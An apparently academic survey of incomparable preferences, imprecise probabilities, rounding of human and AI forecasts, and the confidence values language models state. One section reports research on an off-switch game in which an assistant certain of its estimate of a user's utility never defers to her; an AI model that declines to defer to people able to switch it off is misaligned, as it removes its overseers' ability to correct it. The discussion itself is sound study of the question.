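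John Broome attributes these cases to vagueness. He imagines comparing Stonehenge with a range of churches, ordered from the least impressive to the most. Stonehenge is more impressive than the churches at the bottom and less impressive than those at the top. For some churches in between, it is indeterminate which is more impressive, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. In those cases it isn't true that neither is more impressive, so premise 1 fails. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the related criticism that the argument can't distinguish strict incomparability from indeterminacy caused by the vagueness of "better than".

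Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. Suppose some churches in the middle are incomparable with Stonehenge, so that it is false that either is more impressive. The upper boundary of this group is presumably vague. For a church in the vague region, it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive, but neither true nor false that the church is. Broome holds that this imbalance is enough to make the church more impressive. But then the boundary is sharp, which is hard to believe. He concludes that, throughout the middle zone, it is indeterminate whether the church is more impressive. Critics have offered counterexamples to the inference from this imbalance to "more impressive".

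Finally, an exact ranking may exist without anyone knowing it. Some philosophers say this about vague words in general. They think, for example, that an exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, and that we can't find out what it is. If they are right, either Mozart and Michelangelo were exactly equal in creativity, which makes premise 3 false, or one of them was more creative, which makes premise 1 false. But this view has difficulty explaining why an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. If a person is unsure which is better but gives them the same expected utility, adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer it. To explain why it doesn't, a defender has to add that she doesn't know her own expected utilities precisely either.

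### What choices could reveal

An interviewer could try to separate noise from a gap in someone's preferences by improving option A in steps and recording how often the person picks it over B. Suppose one person values A and B equally at first, and the noise in each of her judgements is 1. Another person can't rank the two until A has improved by 2, and tosses a coin until then.

| Improvement to A | Rate of choosing A, with exact values and noise | Rate of choosing A, with a gap and a coin |
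|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 100% |

With noise, every improvement raises the rate a little. With a gap, nothing happens until the improvement is large.

The test requires the interviewer to measure the choice rate before and after the improvement, which takes many choices if the improvement is small. To have a 95% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 52.8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs about 6,800 choices for each of the two pairs. An improvement of 1 needs only about 70 per pair, but it may be large enough to make two unrankable options rankable.

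She also has to know how large the noise is, which she normally estimates from the choice rates. If the rate barely moves, someone who believes in exact values can say this pair is unusually noisy. The shape of the whole curve is better evidence, since noise should produce a smooth rise and a gap should produce a flat stretch followed by a jump. But if the gap has blurred edges, as Broome would expect, the jump becomes a slope and the two curves look more alike.

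*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an alternative to tossing a coin when someone is forced to choose. Suppose the patient has two utilities, one for years of life and one for freedom, and prefers a plan only if it is better on both. If she has to choose between plans that she can't rank, she gives years a weight *w* and freedom a weight 1 − *w*, and picks the plan with the higher weighted total. The weight varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value *t*.

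Suppose *t* is one half, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the operation scores 2 units higher than the drugs on years and 2 units lower on freedom. She will choose the operation half the time. If the surgeon raises its score on years by 0.1, it still scores lower on freedom, so the gap remains, but she now chooses it whenever *w* is above 0.488, which is about 55% of the time. The small shift that was supposed to be a sign of noise can therefore also come from a real gap.

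The general formula is

P(x over y) ≈ Φ((*t*Δ₁ + (1 − *t*)Δ₂)/(τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the advantages of x over y on the two utilities, and τ is the standard deviation of the weight. This has the same form as Thurstone's formula, except that the noise now grows with the disagreement between the two utilities. One difference can still show up in choices. If x is very different from y but slightly better on both utilities, the patient will pick x every time, whereas a noisy judge will sometimes make a mistake. To run that test, the interviewer would need to know what the patient cares about, and how the options compare on each count.

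Letting people decline to choose helps, but declining doesn't show that two options can't be ranked, because a person with a detection threshold would also decline when the options are close. Some patterns of answers rule out a fixed threshold. Suppose the patient prefers the drug plan with free parking to the plain drug plan, and prefers the drug plan with parking and a private room to both, but declines to choose between any of these and the operation. With a fixed threshold of 1, each clear preference means a gap of more than 1, so the best and worst drug plans are more than 2 apart, and the operation can't be within 1 of both. A noisy judge could still give these answers if her errors cancel out when she compares one drug plan with another.

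Benavoli and colleagues use undecided answers to learn more than one utility. In their example, one option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on a person's two utilities, and another scores 9.1 and 8.88. Each option is better on one utility, so the person keeps both. From 100 choices among 60 options, their method recovered how each utility orders the options. It could not recover the size of the differences between them, because the choices don't contain that information.

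### How a rational person can look irrational

Benavoli and colleagues are mainly concerned with what an AI system will infer from forced choices. They study a game in which an AI assistant considers replacing the current course of action with a new one. The assistant can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human, who either approves the action or switches the assistant off. It aims to maximise the human's utility, which it has to learn from her choices.

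Suppose the assistant knows the user's utility exactly. If she never makes mistakes, deferring to her is as good as choosing for her. If she does make mistakes, deferring is never the best move. For example, if the new action is 1 unit better and the noise in her judgment is 1, she will approve it only 76% of the time, so deferring gains 0.76 on average, while acting at once gains 1. An assistant that is uncertain of her utility may do better to defer, because it can learn about her utility from her decision.

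Now suppose she has two utilities and never errs, but has to choose even when they rank the options differently. The weights she gives them vary, so she sometimes reverses her choice, and the reversals fit the formula for noise. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility will treat the reversals as mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate of that utility, it will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with a related setup, in which people had one utility and real noise. An assistant that kept only a best estimate of the utility never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

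Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't rank two options, and giving the assistant several utilities to learn. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the alternatives. Developers usually train language models on forced choices between two answers, which Benavoli and colleagues call "flawed from the start". Their proof supports a narrower criticism, that forced choices can discard information an assistant needs. An assistant that models its own uncertainty may still defer, even when it mistakes a person's inability to rank two options for noise.

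### Does a capable agent have to rank everything?

Gaps seem to leave an agent open to exploitation, so one might expect better AI systems to have fewer of them. Suppose an agent owns the Fabergé egg. She has no preference between the egg and the album, so she may swap the egg for the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she may swap back, ending up with the same egg and one dollar less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

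Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that her preferences allow these trades but don't require them. She might stop at the album and lose nothing. He therefore designed a scheme that works against a more cautious agent. This agent knows in advance that she will get up to four offers, that the first one she accepts is final, and that she keeps the egg for free if she declines them all. She also avoids any move that might lead to something worse and can't lead to something better.

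| Offer | What she gets if she accepts | Her reasoning, working back from offer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, minus $1 | Accept, because declining might lead to the egg minus $2 and can't lead to anything she prefers |
| 2 | The egg, minus $2 | Might accept, since she has no preference between this and the album |
| 3 | The album | Accept, because declining might lead to the album minus $1 |
| 4 | The album, minus $1 | Might accept, since she has no preference between this and the egg |

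So she takes the first offer and pays a dollar for an egg that she could have kept for nothing.

This argument assumes that only the options still open to her should affect each choice. Thornley's proposed agent instead follows a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it declines the egg minus $1, it will refuse the egg minus $2. If it then declines the album, it will refuse the album minus $1. It ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing. Thornley shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can predict its own later choices.

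Gustafsson answers that an option you have given up is a sunk cost and shouldn't influence what you do next. That may be a good point about rationality, but it doesn't rule out building an agent with Thornley's policy or producing one through training. The policy does complicate measurement. An agent that has turned down the egg will always pick the album over the egg minus a dollar, so an observer who sees only the later choices will think the agent ranks the two, when its choice actually depends on the earlier offers.

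Thornley's broader aim was to refute the claim that "coherence theorems" force capable agents to maximise expected utility. Writers on AI risk had often said that any other agent would follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. *There are no coherence theorems* goes through the theorems they cited. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Leonard Savage are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

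One critic responded to *There are no coherence theorems* with a short proof that an agent with circular preferences is open to a money pump. The proof describes an agent by how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, which, as the critic acknowledged, already assumes completeness. The critic and Thornley eventually agreed on the mathematics, but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or just left out an assumption. Another commenter found completeness reasonable, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it and doesn't seem stupid. Candidates include a system that falls back on a default action in unfamiliar situations, whatever trade it is offered, and a system that copies the gaps in the human preferences it learned from.

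Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that there is a sound exploitation argument for completeness, at least if the aim is only to model how AI systems behave. But he rejects the wider argument, partly because nobody has found an exploitation argument for the continuity axiom. The closest argument shows that some agents who violate continuity would pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small the risk becomes, which isn't a guaranteed loss.

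His other reason is that a capable agent may gain little from being unexploitable. Company boards face fierce competition, but many of them decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each member's ranking is consistent. A mixture of rankings within one person can produce the same circle. To exploit a board, somebody would have to know about the circle, want to use it and have the right things to trade. Fraud and threats are often easier, and they work even on agents who satisfy every axiom. The effort needed to remove every inconsistency could instead go into something more useful, such as better financial reasoning.

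Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that the pressure to be competent will push AI systems closer to satisfying the axioms, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. If so, we might expect a capable system to have fine-grained preferences over things it trades regularly, and gaps in its preferences elsewhere.

### Systems that leave some options unranked

Some writers think that AI systems should have such gaps. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from results in ethics showing that no complete ranking can satisfy certain sets of plausible principles. One set has four principles about populations, including that adding people with lives worth living, while making everyone else better off, doesn't make a population worse. Together, the four principles require a circle of populations in which each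 is at least as good as the next, and at least one is strictly better than the next. Eckersley says that people facing such choices may be "torn" between objectives, which is not the same as being indifferent.

A system could avoid the contradiction by leaving some pairs in the circle unranked. Eckersley proves that it must do this for at least two of the principles. If it left only one pair unranked, transitivity along the rest of the circle would rank that pair anyway.

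Alternatively, the system could assign a probability to each claim that one option is better than another. This fits the view that a correct ranking exists but we don't know it. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the *n* requirements in a circle, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/*n* or more. With four requirements, the system can't give all four a probability above 75%, no matter how much evidence it has or how many digits it computes.

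Eckersley suggests that a system that can't rank its options could wait, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better action, treat the options as equal or do research to settle the choice. If it can assign probabilities, it could take the option most likely to be best when that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives.

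Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that robots could easily recognise parity, because it isn't transitive. Mozart may be on a par with both Michelangelo and a slightly better Michelangelo, but those two aren't on a par with each other. Laitinen and Sahlgren infer that training data would have to record parity separately for each pair, which would make the datasets hugely complex. This seems too pessimistic, because the two-utility model of Benavoli and colleagues produces the same pattern from two numbers per option. Incomparability isn't transitive either, so the difficulty isn't specific to Chang's theory of parity.

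Their argument about commitment is stronger. Chang suggests that a person facing options on a par can commit to one, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Laitinen and Sahlgren deny that robots can create reasons in this way, and they don't think designers can do it for them in advance. A designer can program a robot always to choose P over R, but the same problem returns if the robot meets a slightly improved R. They tentatively suggest that the robot could treat both options as good enough and toss a coin. They also warn that systems guided by very precise calculations may be making an error, because it may be indeterminate which option is better.

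The legal scholar Allan McCay expects incommensurability to limit what AI can do. In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a summary of his 2025 journal article, he says it could slow the automation of legal work, where justice may conflict with efficiency. He argues that a system that couldn't resolve such conflicts rationally would be only "super-ish" and harder to align with human values. He proposes a kind of Turing test for these decisions, and in a later post, *An incommensurability benchmark?*, he asks readers how to design one. Such a test would be hard to score, because there is no correct choice between options that truly can't be ranked. It could still check whether a system recognizes such options, whether a trivial improvement to one of them sways it, and whether it avoids options that are worse in every respect.

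A commenter on McCay's summary objected that almost every action has some chance of trading one incommensurable value for another, so an agent that took incommensurability seriously could never act. This assumes that an agent must find a best option before acting. An agent with incomplete preferences can take any option that isn't worse than another available one. Still, if pairs of options that can't be ranked are very common, the agent's preferences will rule out few options and most of its choices will be arbitrary.

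The commenter also argued that an agent should give some credence to the values being comparable. If incomparable values provide no reason to choose one option over the other, the agent should act as if the values are comparable, since only then could it have such a reason. But to follow this advice, the agent would need credences about which option is better and by how much, and those may be no more precise than the preferences they are supposed to replace.

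## How precise a probability judgement can be

Replacing preferences with credences helps only if the credences are precise enough to act on. Suppose a patient asks two surgeons how likely their operations are to succeed. One has performed a standard operation 1,000 times, with 700 successes, and says 70%. The other has devised an operation that nobody has tried. He could also say 70%, but philosophers disagree about whether his evidence supports any single number.

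### The case for ranges

A credence can be sharp, meaning a single number, or imprecise, meaning it covers several numbers. In *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), Isaac Levi argued that a rational agent may hold a set of probability functions if she has no good reason to pick one. An option is then admissible if it has the highest expected utility according to at least one function in the set.

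Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) connects the range to prices. For a ticket that pays $1 if the operation succeeds, the lower end of a person's range is the most she would pay to buy it, and the upper end is the least she would accept to sell one. The two prices need not be equal. Walley later proposed a rule for narrowing the range as evidence comes in. After *k* successes in *n* operations, the range runs from *k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*), where *s* is a small number such as 2. That value gives 0 to 1 for the untried operation, 0.58 to 0.75 after seven successes in ten, and 0.699 to 0.701 for the experienced surgeon.

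This range shows only how much the answer still depends on what the surgeon assumed before he had any data. It is not a margin of error. With 700 successes in 1,000 operations, the standard error of the success rate is about 0.014, seven times the width of the range.

James Joyce has defended imprecise credences by arguing that sharp ones go beyond the evidence. If the second surgeon treats every long-run success rate as equally likely, his credence that the first operation will succeed is 1/2. But he is also committed to 90% confidence that the first 100 operations will include between 5 and 95 successes, though he has no evidence for such a definite prediction. The 90% follows because all 101 possible totals are equally likely and 91 of them fall in that interval.

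Ranges have a similar problem at their ends. Thin evidence hardly settles whether the lower end is 0.58 or 0.57. Walley's rule gives exact ends only because someone chose a value for *s*. With *s* = 1, seven successes in ten trials would give a range of 0.64 to 0.73.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga argues that a rational person needs a single number for a probability even when she has very little evidence, because a range would permit her to make a bad sequence of choices. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then more toothpaste, and she has to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

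Suppose her range is 10% to 80%, and she knows she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't. Bet B wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't. Taking both gains $5 for certain, so refusing both is a mistake. For someone with a sharp credence *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. Bet A is worth taking below 60% and bet B above 40%, so anyone with a sharp credence has reason to take at least one. Across her range, the average value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Under Levi's rule, she is allowed to refuse each bet when it is offered, so she may end up with nothing.

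One reply is that she knew about both offers and should consider them together. If she has turned down bet A, she can rule out turning down bet B. Elga objects that bet B offers her exactly what it offers someone who never heard of bet A, so refusing bet A gives her no reason to treat bet B differently. Thornley and Gustafsson have the same disagreement about incomplete preferences. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014), argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong.

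Some rules let her avoid the mistake without looking back at earlier choices. Suppose she judges each course of action by its lowest average value over her range, and plans ahead. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, because it could have an average value of −$7.50, and she will get nothing. If she takes bet A, she will also take bet B, because the pair guarantees $5, while bet A alone could have an average value of −$5. She prefers $5 to nothing, so she takes both. The rule works only if she plans ahead, because she would refuse both bets if she applied it to each offer in isolation.

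Elga's argument concerns what people should do with their credences. If he is right, someone might have to bet as if the chance of toothpaste were 45%, but that wouldn't show that the second digit reflects anything about the bag. The patient's nine forced answers have the same weakness.

### Sharp credences that move easily

Someone with sharp credences can instead represent thin evidence through low resilience, meaning that new evidence would move the credence a lot. Suppose both surgeons have a credence of exactly 70%, and each then sees his next operation fail. In a standard model that gives their initial opinions the weight of two operations, the experienced surgeon's credence falls to 69.9% and his colleague's falls to 47%. The two credences were equally precise, but the experienced surgeon's was more resilient. niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, recommends communicating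 uncertainty through resilience rather than imprecision.

The two accounts predict different behaviour before any new evidence arrives. With a sharp credence of 70%, the second surgeon would buy the $1 ticket at 69 cents and sell one at 71, however easily he might change his mind tomorrow. With a range from 58% to 75%, he would neither buy nor sell at any price between 58 and 75 cents. He might also refuse because he suspects the other party knows more than he does, so a refusal is weak evidence of a range. A lack of resilience matters more when he decides whether to gather evidence before he operates.

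This dispute leaves open how many digits of a stated probability are informative. Forecasts, unlike utilities, can be checked against what happened, so if their last digits carry information, rounding them off should make the forecasts less accurate.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an average score of

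*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Nobody can avoid the *q*(1 − *q*), and the square is the penalty for missing the true chance.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used this score to test the habit of expressing probabilities in words. For example, before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. Defenders of vague language say that world politics is too complex for more precise estimates.

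The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. They cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. Each person made at least 25 forecasts in a year. The top 2% of performers each year became "superforecasters".

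Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into equal bins and rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its bin. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which convey only that something is likely. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven bins to a list of words running from "remote" to "almost certain". With two bins, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, and a forecast of exactly 50% goes to either at random. The table gives the mean increase in Brier score across questions, with the median in brackets.

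| Group | Mean original score | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

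Sorting probability judgements into two or three bins clearly discards information, even when untrained people make the judgements. With seven bins, the mean loss of 1.9% for all forecasters is not statistically significant, but the median loss is.

Friedman and colleagues got the 562% by calculating a percentage change for each question and then averaging the percentages. The superforecasters' average score can't have risen by that much, because it would have gone from 0.093 to about 0.62, and a forecast of 25% or 75% can never score worse than 0.5625. Suppose a superforecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen. With two bins, the 2% becomes 25%, and the score rises from 0.0004 to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high. A few such questions raise the mean a lot but barely change the median.

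Much of the superforecasters' measured loss from rounding comes from the ends of the scale, on questions where they were nearly certain and right. With seven equal bins, the loss averaged 85.8% for forecasts in the outermost bins and 1.8% for those near even odds. The official US scale also has seven bins, but the outermost ones cover only about five percentage points each. Rounding to that scale gave the superforecasters an average loss of 6.1%, compared with 40.4% for equal bins.

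Superforecasters lost accuracy from rounding in every part of the scale, which supports Friedman and colleagues' claim that their finding doesn't depend on extreme forecasts. The size of the loss, however, depends heavily on those forecasts. For all forecasters together, rounding in the outermost bins slightly improved the median score. Many people were presumably too confident there, and rounding moved their forecasts towards the middle.

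### Do single percentage points matter?

Seven equal bins are each about 14 percentage points wide, so these results don't show that single points carry information. The forecasts also provide little data for testing that, because 49% of them were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five, all of which would be unchanged by rounding to the nearest five.

Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bins at which the median loss was no longer statistically detectable. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, or about nine percentage points per bin. In one of their regressions, the estimate for a typical untrained man working alone was about three bins. An hour of training in probability added 0.66 of a bin and working in a team added 0.38, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. Friedman and colleagues point out that people who answered more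 questions had higher numbers partly because more data make smaller losses detectable. Superforecasters may well make finer distinctions than the 11.3 bins these data could reveal.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) tested finer steps in an earlier article on the same tournament. Rounding forecasts to the nearest 0.10 made superforecasters' scores significantly worse, but the other groups lost accuracy only when the step was 0.33. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, says superforecasters lost accuracy even at 0.05, but the article reports a significant loss only at 0.10.

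Failing to find an effect at 0.05 would be only weak evidence that there is none, because the expected loss is tiny. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, moving a forecast by *d* adds *d*² to the average score. But on any one question, the move helps or hurts by roughly 2*d* times the gap between forecast and outcome, which is far larger than *d*² when *d* is small. The number of questions needed to detect the loss therefore grows as 1/*d*², as it did with repeated comparisons of treatment plans. The next table shows how many questions are needed for a 95% chance of detecting the loss with a 5% risk of a false alarm, assuming one forecaster, independent questions and an average original score of 0.15.

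| Rounding to the nearest | Average loss in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.00083 | about 7,800 |
| 5 points | 0.00021 | about 31,000 |
| 1 point | 0.000008 | about 780,000 |

Pooling many forecasters on each question reduces these numbers, since the forecasters' rounding errors partly cancel. But with 380 questions, the tournament was unlikely to show whether 63% is a better forecast than 65%.

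*The Probability Conflation* (2023) challenges Tetlock and colleagues to prove that changing an estimate from 15% to 17% makes a difference in any practical situation. The difference is very small by the Brier score, since saying 15% when the true chance is 17% worsens the expected score by 0.0004. But the Brier score weights every question equally, which someone deciding about a rare disaster wouldn't do.

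### Adding noise instead of rounding

niplav objects to bins of equal width because they treat 96% and 99.99999% as being about as similar as 51% and 55%. One of those forecasts leaves a 1 in 25 chance of being wrong and the other leaves 1 in 10 million. The proposed remedy is to work in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which stretches out the ends of the scale. niplav also dislikes rounding because it can improve a forecast by luck. In a small dataset, the score jumps up and down as the rounding gets coarser.

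niplav's method adds random noise to each forecast's log-odds, converts the result back to a probability and scores it with the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. It then increases the width of the noise until the average score has dropped by 0.01, a cut-off that niplav admits is probably arbitrary. The resulting widths are 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.32 for PredictionBook (a site where people record predictions), 1.28 for Good Judgment's prediction markets and 1.19 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. niplav reads a smaller width as greater precision. The units are natural logarithms, to judge from a worked example, although niplav calls them bits. Noise of width 1.50 can move a 50% forecast anywhere from 32% to 68%.

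The method can't detect whether the digits carry information. Shifting the log-odds of an 80% forecast up or down by 1 gives 91.6% or 59.5%. If the event happens, the average log score falls from −0.223 to −0.303. If it doesn't, the score falls from −1.609 to −1.690. The drop is 0.080 in both cases, and algebra shows that the two drops are equal for any forecast and any symmetric noise. The outcomes therefore affect the result only through sampling error. The drop depends only on where the forecasts lie and is larger for forecasts near 50%, so the platform estimates mostly show how often people on each platform gave extreme forecasts.

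Despite its faults, rounding distinguishes informative digits from random ones. niplav imagines an overprecise forecaster called Omar who says "24.566%" when he can distinguish only steps of ten points. If his extra digits are random, rounding them away should improve his Brier score, whereas a forecaster whose extra digits were informative would do worse. Adding noise worsens both forecasters' scores, because it adds error even to digits that are already random.

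A coarse judgement also differs from a noisy one. Suppose a forecaster's estimates scatter smoothly around the true chance with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Rounding her forecasts to the nearest five loses a little information, because 63 and 64 both become 65, although the true chance behind a 64 is slightly higher on average. But her scatter adds 0.0025 to her Brier score, and the rounding adds only 0.0002. As in Thurstone's model, the extra digits always carry some information, but they matter little once the rounding step is smaller than the noise.

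### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on some sets of questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. However, professionals took the top four places in the individual rankings, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

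Results from the benchmark ForecastBench suggest the same conclusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim, saying that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in the company's client work. The article acknowledges that its sample is small, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

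Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar resolution, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether rounding AI forecasts makes them less accurate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tried instructing models not to favour round numbers unnecessarily, but such an instruction changes the digits a model writes without testing whether they are informative.

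The closest evidence comes from running the same model several times on one question. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the variance between runs, and the Brier score falls by the amount removed. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. That implies a variance of about 0.011, so a single forecast typically differs from the model's long-run average by about ten percentage points. Rounding that forecast to the nearest ten percentage points should add only about 0.0008 to the score, while the randomness of a single run adds roughly 13 times as much. By the same arithmetic, the average of about 110 runs would be repeatable to within about one percentage point.

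Other systems vary by similar amounts. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran a forecaster built on a small Qwen model twice on the same questions, and its answers differed by six points on average, even though each answer was the median of five samples. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that averaging ten forecasts worked much better than picking one at random. It also warned that studies that ignore this randomness greatly understate how much a model's measured performance can vary.

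Training can reduce the noise. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 past questions. They rewarded each version with one of five scoring rules that give honest forecasts the best average score. Before training, taking the median of five runs lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, which again suggests noise of about ten points. After training with the Brier or the log score, the median helped less, and the implied noise was six or seven points. They also used a statistical method to split the improvement into less bias, more information and less noise. Training with the log score reduced noise the most and training with the Brier score added the most information, but the two resulting models were almost equally accurate.

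Low noise between runs isn't enough to make the digits informative. A model that answered 63.7% to every question would be perfectly repeatable, and averaging runs doesn't remove an error they all share. Only comparison with outcomes can reveal such errors. Turtel and colleagues tested on 965 questions, far fewer than the roughly 31,000 needed to detect the loss of accuracy from rounding to the nearest five percentage points. ForecastBench generates many of its questions automatically from economic and other data series, so a test of that size may be feasible, but related questions would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

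## The scores and confidence values that language models state

When asked how confident it is in an answer, a language model usually gives one of the same few numbers, whereas forecasts that shift by ten percentage points between runs take many different values. Other methods can get hundreds of different values from the same model, but separate tests are needed to show whether those values carry more information.

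### Asking, reading probabilities and repeating

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. The hospital wants a confidence value for each decision, so that staff need to check only the doubtful ones. The simplest way to get this value is to ask the model for it. If the model writes "urgent, 95%", the 95% is called its verbalized confidence.

The hospital could also use the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is one word, the probability of "urgent" relative to "routine" can serve as the confidence value. Apart from small hardware rounding effects, this value is the same on every run. But many companies don't let users see token probabilities. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun,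 Sun and Geng (2026) could get them for only two of their nine models.

A third method is to query the model several times and combine the answers. Counting how often the runs agree gives few levels. With four runs and two possible answers, the majority's share can only be 2/4, 3/4 or 4/4. Averaging the stated confidences gives more levels if they vary between runs. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that repeated self-ratings on the same question had an average standard deviation between 0.021 and 0.127, depending on the model and the test.

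Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, combined the first two methods. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The weighted value is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.7 × 5 = 91.5. (This treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately right.)

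When judging whether film reviews were positive, the open model Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and it stated exactly 95% more than half the time. On each of four tasks, it stated at most 12 different values, while the weighted digits gave between 630 and 2,227. The extra values barely helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5. It rose from 0.661 to 0.670.

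The extra values were more useful for choosing a cut-off. With stated confidence, rejecting 23.6% of the film reviews gave 97.9% accuracy. Reaching 98% required the next available cut-off, which rejected 39.7%. With weighted digits, rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

### Favourite numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the models had to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 (none) to 100 (certain).

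| Model | Most common value | Share of reports with that value | Accuracy at that value | Share of the top three values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
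| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

Small models can repeat the same confidence values even more often. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

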